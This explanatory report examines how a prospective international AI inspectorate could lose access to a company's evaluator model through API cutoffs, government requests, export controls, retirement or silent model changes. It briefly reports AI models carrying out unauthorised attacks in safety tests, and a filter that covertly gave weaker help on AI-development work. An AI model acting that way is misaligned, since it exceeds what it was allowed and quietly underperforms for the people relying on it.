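# How an international AI inspectorate could lose access to a foreign company's model, and how access can be protected

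## What an AI inspectorate is and how it would depend on a foreign model

An international AI inspectorate, which does not yet exist, would check whether states and companies keep an agreement on artificial intelligence. Its officials would collect declarations, visit sites, run tests and report whether a state is keeping its commitments, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspection agency, do for uranium and plutonium.

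Much of the inspectorate's work would be testing AI models and reading their output, and the obvious tool for this is another AI model, the evaluator model. It would probably belong to a company, since few public bodies could build one as good. The provider is the company that owns and serves the evaluator model, and the home state is the state whose law and government the provider must obey. Either may be able to take the model away. A cutoff is any loss of the evaluator model that the inspectorate did not choose.

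### Proposals for an inspectorate

Governments have so far only asked for an international AI inspectorate. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. The President of Finland's office published the call on 21 September. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed it by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Later that month, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but the channel is for contact, not inspection. In October, some 400 scientists called in an open letter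 for a body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of security incidents, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

Only private drafts describe how an inspectorate would work. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The treaty would set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). A conference of all member states would decide overall policy. An Executive Council below it would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A Technical Secretariat would carry out inspections. The drafters call their numbers guesses and say they have no expertise in international law, so the text is best read as a worked example.

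Two of the draft's rules matter for the evaluator model. A simple majority of the council can approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site under suspicion, and no member has a veto. The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations unless two thirds of the council agree to an exception. The ban would make it hard to train a new first-rate evaluator model, so the ISIA would have to choose mainly among models older than the treaty.

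The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants superintelligence banned, published a proposed agreement with a different design in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement replaces the ISIA with a Coalition Technical Body under a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council decides unanimously, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions. MIRI chose these two countries because they lead the world in AI by a substantial margin, which also makes them the most likely home states of an evaluator model. A home state with a veto can stop an inspection openly, in the council. Under the ISIA's rules, the other members can outvote the home state, and its control over the evaluator model is then one of the few ways it has left to resist an inspection.

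### When states inspect each other and when they use an institution

Whether an inspectorate would exist depends on who signs the agreement. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used a database of arms-control agreements from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to count who does the inspecting in 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements, dated 1959 to 2015. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In multilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty did the work in 26%, and an existing outside organisation did it in 21%.

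Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* uses the same 99 mechanisms, though it counts 33 treaties rather than 31, and offers two reasons for the pattern. The first is that two states can manage mutual visits, but a hundred states cannot easily arrange thousands of them. The second is that a losing party finds it harder to dismiss findings as political when they come from a neutral secretariat.

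Judging by this record, an agreement between the United States and China alone would most likely send American inspectors into Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors into American ones. Each team could bring its own country's models, so relying on a foreign evaluator would hardly be a problem. It becomes a problem when many states join the agreement and hand inspections to a common body that has no AI industry of its own.

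Chennery and colleagues found that institutions carry out only 21% of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 that provide for challenge verification. The exact share deserves little weight because the sample is small and the analysis came out of a two-day research sprint. It is still plausible that institutions handle a larger share of challenge verification than of other mechanisms. That would be a problem for an AI inspectorate, because somebody has a reason to interrupt a contested inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that states have historically not used challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. They propose automatic triggers, so that unusual computing activity starts an inspection without any state having to accuse another. However, an automatic trigger is of limited use if the patron is also the evaluator model's home state.

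### One inspection from start to finish

One reason for an inspectorate to use an evaluator model is that it will struggle to hire enough people who can judge a frontier model unaided. IAEA and chemical-weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The volume of material to review is another reason, especially if auditors get comprehensive access to the major American and Chinese AI companies, as *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes.

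Suppose a member state of the ISIA declares a planned training run of 5 × 10²³ operations. This is below the ban but above 10²², the level at which the draft treaty requires an advance report. The state hands over the training code and an estimate of the computing power, and gives ISIA officials supervised access to the data. The ISIA first uses the evaluator model at this stage, to read the code and flag anything that doesn't match the declaration.

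Nuclear inspectors already have a modest version of such help. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database in which the IAEA gathers news reports, papers and commercial announcements twice a day. Software tags each item and uses AI to rank its relevance to safeguards, and an analyst then confirms or discards the item by hand. Without the ranking, the analysts could continue, but more slowly. ISIA officials would be worse off without a model because they would have a whole training codebase to review, and the draft treats a lack of response within 30 days as approval. The agency can extend the period by giving notice, but the state can appeal against excessive delay. If the ISIA lost access to the model in the fourth week, it would have to either extend the review, which it might then have to defend on appeal, or let the approval take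 effect without a full check.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) name three difficulties in testing the model itself: making sure that the inspectors have the right model, keeping the test secure for both sides, and making the test effective.

The ISIA can check that it has the right model without using an evaluator. It may ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, and use ordinary cryptographic methods to compare them with the version in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and hides each party's data from the other.

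Where the evaluator model runs affects security. Under *Article XIII* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, ISIA officials test models at the agency's own facilities or at computing sites it monitors, and states gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Running the evaluator model on its provider's servers is hard to reconcile with that rule, because every answer from the model under test would go to the provider for grading, and the provider may be a direct competitor of the company under inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, describes two settings that would reduce this exposure. One is confidential computing, in which the developer and evaluator run code that both can review and learn only the final result, though the board doubts that it would hold against every state-level attacker. The other is a neutral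 data centre that the parties build and guard together.

The inspectorate would rely on the evaluator model most for effective testing. The evaluator writes the test tasks, plays the user or the attacker, and follows up on each answer, perhaps many thousands of times. It then grades the transcripts, while officials read a sample to check the grading. Scher and Thiergart also saw an advantage in "a mutually trusted AI system", which could examine another model and report a verdict without revealing either side's secrets. They said this would depend on favourable developments in AI. It would also depend on both sides trusting the system, which they may not do if one government controls it.

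The officials would also want human testimony, and *Article IX* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft includes interviews with researchers among its possible methods. The evaluator model is useful but not essential for checking the answers against logs and documents. People make the finding and decide whether to order a pause in the training run. If the state disputes the finding, however, **the ISIA must be able to repeat the tests with the same evaluator model**, possibly months after the inspectors have left.

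Some of this is not yet possible. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, likewise describe the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more testing.

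### Forms of access and who can stop them

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. Most customers do not have the weights and instead use an API (application programming interface) to send text over the internet to computers that run the model and receive text back. An intermediate option is to keep a copy of the model on machines that the inspectorate rents in a third company's data centre.

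Having a copy of a model does not by itself give an inspectorate permission to use it. A licence from the provider is a contract term that allows a customer to use the model. A licence from a government is an official permit, which export-control law may require before anyone sends an item abroad or releases it to a foreign person. Sanctions are broader, and prohibit those under a government's jurisdiction from dealing with a person or body it has listed. Escrow is a protection against losing access. The provider deposits the model's weights with a third party, who must release them when stated conditions are met.

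| Form of access | Provider | Cloud company | Chip supplier | Home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | Can close the account or withdraw the model at once | Can stop hosting the provider | Has little direct hold | Can order the provider to stop |
| Copy in a third party's cloud | Can end the licence and may be able to withdraw the copy | Can close the account or switch off the machines | Has little direct hold | Can order the provider to stop, and the cloud company too if it has jurisdiction |
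| Weights on the inspectorate's own machines | Can end the licence and the updates, but cannot normally switch the model off | Has no hold | Can refuse new chips, spare parts and software support | Can refuse an export licence before delivery; afterwards can forbid updates and support |

The home state appears in every row, but when it can best use its power depends on how the inspectorate gets the model. If the inspectorate uses an API, the state can act on any day of the contract, with immediate effect. If the weights are on the inspectorate's own machines, the state has the most power before delivery. Afterwards it can make further support unlawful, but it cannot switch the model off. The chip supplier's power takes effect slowly, as equipment ages and breaks down.

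Keeping a copy of the model in a third party's cloud keeps the test transcripts off the provider's own servers, but it adds a company that could refuse access. If that company comes from a different country than the provider, a second government could also block access. Keeping the weights on local machines carries a similar risk, because the host country could seize the machines or cut off their electricity. An inspectorate would need guarantees from its host country whatever it agreed with the provider.

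### Whom the home state is quarrelling with

An inspectorate can lose access for reasons that aren't political, because providers retire old models for all customers on commercial schedules. When a government causes the cutoff, much depends on that government's role in the inspection.

The provider's home state may be under inspection, as when an American evaluator model tests an American company's system. The government then has an interest in the result, and so does the provider, which may compete with the inspected company or be the same firm. Both the government and the provider could gain from stopping a test that is going badly.

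When an inspection targets a rival of the provider's home state, the home state will usually want it to continue, but the rival may object. A Chinese company tested by an American model has reason to fear that the model will grade it unfairly or that transcripts will reach the US government, and the Chinese government may refuse entry to inspectors who bring the model. The inspectorate then cannot use its evaluator for that inspection, even though the provider has not withdrawn access.

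The home state may also be in dispute with the inspectorate itself, over its budget, its director or an earlier finding, even if no particular inspection is at issue. A cutoff would then stop the inspectorate's work everywhere at once, including in countries not involved in the dispute. This is the kind of dispute in which sanctions become a danger.

None of these situations has yet occurred with an AI inspectorate, but there are partial comparisons. Reuters reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, went without early access to American laboratories' models until the Trump administration lifted its block in October 2026. AISI studies those models, whereas an inspectorate would use one as a tool. If AISI loses access to a model, it can say nothing new about that model, and testing another is no substitute. An inspectorate that lost its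 model would be hampered in every open inspection, but it could look for a replacement. AISI's experience is therefore good evidence of how a government can close off access, but not of how well an inspectorate would cope afterwards. Ordinary customers are a closer comparison for that, because they too use a model as a tool. In June 2026 all users of two Anthropic models lost access to them after a US export-control decision, as the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed in a written answer. Few of those customers, though, had to defend their results before a hostile government.

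## Companies that suspend or withhold access, and governments that ask them to

A provider can cut off an inspectorate's API access without any law or formal order, either on its own initiative or because a government has asked it to. In September 2026 AISI went without a new Anthropic model, and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received an older one after a five-month wait. In both cases outsiders found it hard to tell who had made the decision.

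### How a provider ends API access

Each API customer has a key, a secret string that its software sends with every request. The provider's servers check the key before they run the model. The provider can revoke a key in moments, and its servers then return an error instead of running the model. An inspectorate whose key stopped working during a test would still have the transcripts it had saved, but it could not finish the test or repeat it.

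A provider can shut out a whole country by blocking internet addresses and payment cards from there. Customers can get around such a block by routing their traffic through another country, so a provider may also check who the customer is. In 2025 Anthropic adopted a rule barring Chinese-owned customers, even those operating outside China. Rules like this could still restrict an inspectorate's access, even though it has no owner. If China joined the agreement, some of the inspectorate's staff and money would come from China, and its inspectors might need to use the model inside Chinese data centres. The inspectorate would need a written exemption before it started work.

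A provider can also leave an account open but lower its usage limit, which is the amount of text the customer may send and receive in a given time. A review that needs many thousands of test conversations might then take weeks instead of days. The inspectorate would struggle to show that the provider meant to obstruct it, because providers also tighten limits when they are short of computing power.

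Filters on the model's answers can have a similar effect. Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, according to its product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. An inspectorate with an ordinary account would get Fable, and the safeguards might block some of the tasks it needed most, such as devising an attack to try on the model under test. It could apply for Mythos, but the application routes are for security teams and life scientists. Anthropic also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and an inspected state might well object to that.

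Providers' standard terms of service generally allow all of this. They typically let the provider suspend an account because of suspected misuse, a security risk or a legal duty. They also typically let it serve only the countries it lists and change the models it offers. Most customers accept these terms as written, but an inspectorate that wanted firmer promises would have to negotiate its own contract.

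Even in a supported country, customers cannot always get every model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, tbreak noted that the United Arab Emirates is on the company's list of supported countries. Customers there could buy Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen the group.

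### How the White House gained a say over early access

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a group of vetted organisations, which it called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. At that stage the companies picked the members themselves.

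On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order concerns "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. It gave government departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government work together to choose. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, and it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government in court.

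An inspectorate would fit poorly on the trusted-partner list, because the stated purpose of early access is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and checking compliance with a treaty does neither. If the government left an inspectorate off the list, the inspectorate could not rely on the order to challenge the decision. The best evaluator models would probably count as covered, since models that are good at programming and reasoning tend to be good at hacking too.

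The US government began restricting models before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models. Later that month two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day, when it announced a limited preview. The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

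Reports of a wider system rely more on unnamed sources. A July CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which companies and bodies could have the latest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, took CNBC's report to mean that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now needed government approval.

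Officials met technology leaders on 4 August to finalise the framework. It applies only to closed models, which their developers tightly control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). It would therefore not cover an inspectorate running a model with published weights. The government did not publish the text, and companies struggled to understand the trusted-partner programme, as The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, asked whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An inspectorate would need to know this before choosing an American provider.

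Conner had already argued, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework was voluntary in name only and that the June export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer. The order's wording, however, suggests that the framework was voluntary. A legal analysis in Just Security explains that the administration would have avoided a compulsory system because no statute supported one, so the courts would have blocked it.

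These two accounts are compatible, because a government can ask for something it cannot require, and a company that has just watched a competitor lose access to its own market has reason to agree. OpenAI's statement confirms that the government made a request and that the company complied, but not that the company was afraid of export controls.

### The UK AI Security Institute and Mythos 5.1

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the UK government set up in 2023, depends on companies to volunteer their models. In April 2026 it tested Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated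 that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was also using the next version, Mythos 5, that summer. In a later incident report, AISI described 122 test runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5, and dated the unauthorised behaviour it found to 25–28 July. This is hard to reconcile with Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, which reported that only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5 after the export controls ended on 30 June. Perhaps AISI had an unannounced exemption.

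Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, as the Financial Times first reported (summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable US organisations did receive Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company. It told IT Pro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its public release only the week before (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

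A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The White House wanted to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

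The press accounts disagree about when the White House made this request and how strong it was. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (2026) connects the request with the models of 22 September. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that it led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, which would put it before 1 September. Butcher also wrote that the White House had "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, whereas Politico reported that it had asked them to. The difference matters because an order would need a legal basis that a court could examine.

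The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position. According to Butcher's summary of the report, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it privately. Reuters repeated the report in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), but received no immediate reply from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic.

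AISI kept publishing throughout this period. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and on 23 October it published an investigation of what Mythos 5 had done in July. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists posts up to 26 October, and none of their titles or summaries mentions Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. This is weak evidence about whether access had resumed, because two weeks is a short time to test a model and publish the results.

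AISI could carry on because it still had older models to study. An inspectorate that could not get a new version would likewise keep using its existing evaluator, at least until the provider retired it. But the old evaluator would fall behind quickly. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, compared with 61.7% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. An inspectorate one release behind might miss dangerous abilities in the models it was testing.

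### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

ENISA resembles an inspectorate more closely than AISI does, because it serves many states and has no large domestic AI industry. Its agreement with Anthropic allows it to study the model and use it for cyber defence, but not for attack. A similar condition would be a serious problem for an inspectorate, because its evaluators have to play the attacker in many tests.

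Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in late May, after the EU had lobbied for it. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic could reach into EU computer systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. They also had to agree on how the European side would keep the model secure, a source told Agence Europe for *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

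The June export controls interrupted this process. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos and more than three months after the agreement in principle. By comparison, it received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, as The Next Web reported in *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

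Some of the delay came from the US government and some from ordinary bargaining over security and access. An inspectorate could shorten the bargaining by settling these terms before it needs a model. As a step in this direction, the European Commission and ENISA are working with the EU's Joint Research Centre on a secure testing platform, which they plan to have ready by the end of 2026.

Political pressure may also have helped ENISA get access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for it in a letter to the Commission. On 2 August the EU's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable, and the Commission said it would seek access to models if necessary. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 in September, but the Commission has not said whether the pressure made any difference.

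The EU rules let regulators examine a model for the risks it poses, but they do not oblige a company to supply a model as a tool for examining other companies' systems. An inspectorate should therefore be careful about relying on them for that kind of access. Similarly, a treaty that gave an inspectorate the right to test every frontier model could still leave it without a model to do the testing with.

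### Telling a company's decision from a government's request

When AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had decided this alone or the White House had asked for it. Anthropic could have had its own reasons, such as limiting the spread of a model with strong hacking skills. Comparing what happened with successive models is one of the few ways to check.

| Model | Date in 2026 | AISI | ENISA |
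|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Announced 7 April | Tested it in April | Began talks about Mythos in late May |
| Mythos 5.1 | Released 1 September | Did not receive it before release | Did not have it when testing of Mythos 5 began |
| GPT-6 Astra | Released 3 September | Tested it before release | Received it within about a week |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Released 22 September | Reportedly did not receive them | Not known |

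Early in September, it was reasonable to think Mythos 5.1 was an exception. The Next Web suggested waiting for the next launch. If neither Anthropic's next frontier model nor OpenAI's reached AISI, the institute would have lost the access its work depends on. The late September reports pointed to that outcome, and the US official's remark to Politico suggested that this was settled policy.

However, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which it should not have been able to do if the policy covered every new frontier model. The US government was only asking companies to let it test first, so it may have finished its own tests of Astra by then. Alternatively, the request may have come after 3 September, in which case something else explains Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct. An inspectorate would likewise have to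 decide whether to complain to the company or to the government without knowing which was responsible.

Commentators also disagree about the motive. According to The Next Web, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, foreign institutes' dependence on early access to American models may look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more worried about safety, because AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI.

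The administration's stated reason, that it wanted to secure US systems first, fits the reported reversal fairly well, because a security review should end and this restriction apparently did. But a protectionist government can also give way when an ally complains, so the reversal does not rule out a protectionist motive. The motive would matter to an inspectorate mainly because it affects how long the inspectorate would wait for access. If the aim was to keep foreigners from overseeing American companies, the government would have even more reason to withhold models from an international inspectorate than from AISI.

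**An informal request leaves an inspectorate with no order to appeal.** A formal order has an issuer, a date and a legal basis, and the affected company can challenge it in court. Here the government made its request in private, and the companies could present their compliance as their own choice. A provider that withholds a new model breaches no contract unless it promised to supply that model. The provider may be the only party able to challenge the government, but it has little reason to do so for a foreign customer.

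The remaining option is diplomacy, which apparently worked for the UK. The reversal came 17 days after Politico's report, but almost six weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. A similar request that covered an evaluator already in use and lasted as long could outlast the ISIA draft's 30-day review period. The UK also had the advantage of being a close American ally with its own minister to argue its case. An inspectorate in dispute with Washington would have to ask its member states to lobby for it, and some might prefer the inspection to fail.

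All these cases involve American companies, so they provide little evidence of how a Chinese provider would respond to a private request from Beijing. Outsiders would probably find such a request at least as hard to detect as the American one, which they learned of because officials spoke to journalists.

Some critics want to make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said on X that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). If Britain made testing compulsory, the White House could still ask companies to withhold their models, but a company would then have to choose openly between refusing the request and breaking the law. If it broke the law, AISI could go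 to court in Britain.

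## Retired and altered models, and the cost of replacing an evaluator

An inspectorate on good terms with every government could still lose its evaluator model when the provider retires it. Providers also alter models that stay in service, for example by adding a safety filter. Retirement or alteration can leave an inspectorate unable to repeat a test or to compare this year's findings with last year's.

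### How a provider retires a model

Retirement is the scheduled end of service for one version of a model. The provider announces a shutdown date and from then on usually calls the model deprecated. Customers can keep using it until that date, after which their requests fail. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, they return a 404 ("not found") error.

Providers retire models mainly to free computing capacity for new ones. The cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise different amounts of notice before retiring a model.

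| Provider | Promised notice | Recent example | Requests after the final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retired on 30 November | Fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants; sometimes only about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 and o3: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December | Fail on the standard API |
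| Google | No fixed minimum stated | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on 2 November 2026, withdrawn on 1 December | Fail for some models, go to a newer model for others |

In 2025, Anthropic gave users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 about six months' notice, but every retirement it has announced since December 2025 came with between 60 and 62 days' notice. Claude Opus 4.1, which has the date 5 August 2025 in its name, stopped working exactly a year later. Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months, and Opus 4.5 will have lasted nearly 15. At that rate, an inspectorate would need at least eight evaluators in ten years.

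The 60-day promise covers publicly released models, so it may not cover the restricted ones an inspectorate would most want. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 but has not yet set a retirement date. It says it will not retire Mythos 5.2 before 9 November 2027, though it calls its dates tentative.

OpenAI promises more notice but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. It has also departed from its schedule without giving a reason. On 14 October 2026 it told users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that both would end on 14 January 2027, which gave them three months' notice, although both appear to be general models entitled to six. Customised versions of a model end with the model they were built on, so an inspectorate that had trained its own grader on GPT-4.1 would lose that too. Providers can also withdraw the tools around a model, and OpenAI set 30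 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its system for running and grading evaluations.

OpenAI has given notice that it will shut down a preview of its GPT-5.5 cybersecurity model on 1 February 2027. It recommends that customers switch to the most capable cyber model "available to you". Two customers with different clearance could therefore end up with different replacements, which would be especially awkward for an inspectorate.

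Google's rules also affect the state under inspection, which may want to repeat a test before it accepts the result. Google Cloud blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before. A state that opened an account only after an adverse finding could have been shut out while the inspectorate still had access.

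At the time, Google said the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay in service until further notice. Just over six weeks later, it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash with four weeks' warning, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of the company's announcements.

### Fixed names and moving names

A customer chooses a model by putting its name in each request. Some names refer to a single version and often include a date, as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 does. Companies reassign other names to different versions over time. For example, gemini-flash-latest referred to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash from January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. An inspectorate that used such a name could begin an inspection with one evaluator and finish it with another.

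A fixed model name offers less protection than it seems to, because the company can send requests for that name to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, describing it as its most capable model. On 1 December it announced that requests for Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. Google assures customers that existing software will keep working, and for most of them the redirection is convenient.

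Rerouting an inspectorate's requests to another model would be worse than returning an error message. An error visibly stops the work, whereas rerouting produces a plausible verdict from a model that the inspectorate may never have tested, under the name of one that it has.

### What preserving the weights does for customers

A retired model may become available again. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to offer old models again. **The commitment gives customers no right to use a preserved model.** Anthropic itself says one drawback of retiring models is that researchers lose those they need for comparative studies.

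The one exception has been Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but kept available. It was the first model to go through the full process described in Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reported that Anthropic did so because the model was popular, but made no similar commitment for later models. OpenAI tells developers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by reserving dedicated computing capacity, which they have to request from its sales team.

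An inspectorate could therefore sometimes repeat an old test after a model was retired, but only if the provider agreed. It would have to seek that agreement during a dispute, possibly one in which the provider's home state had a stake. If the provider were willing to supply a frozen copy of the model beforehand, the inspectorate could repeat the test without asking.

### How Fable 5 changed while keeping its name

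A provider can also change how a model behaves without retiring it. Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 and announced three changes to its safety filters within the next two months.

The filters are classifiers, small AI models that screen each request to determine whether the main model may answer it. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the engineering of AI models. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it would block some harmless requests. In Anthropic's apps, blocked requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. API customers received a refusal unless they had turned on automatic retries with the older model.

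The filter for AI development worked differently and would have posed the greatest risk to an inspectorate. When a user asked for help with building frontier language models, Fable 5 would give less effective help. Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's technical documentation, but users could not see when it happened. After an outcry, the company apologised and said it would make the filter visible (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). An inspector who asked the model to check a laboratory's training code for undeclared methods could easily have set off such a filter and received a weaker analysis without knowing it.

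On 12 June Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a US export-control order. The model came back on 1 July with a new cybersecurity filter, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that blocked requests would go to Opus 4.8 and that users would be notified each time. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that some users soon complained that the model had got worse.

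Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, could check because it had tested Fable 5 before the suspension. Its APEX-SWE benchmark measures how often a model completes a software-engineering task on the first attempt. Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June, with a margin of error of 6.2 points (Mercor, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026), and 54.8% in July (Mercor, *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*).

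Nearly all of the loss came from the half of the benchmark that tests finding faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. In the other half, which tests building and connecting systems, the score fell only from 61.33% to 59.33%. On a separate benchmark of professional office work, the returned model solved 243 of 480 tasks and the original solved 246, a negligible difference.

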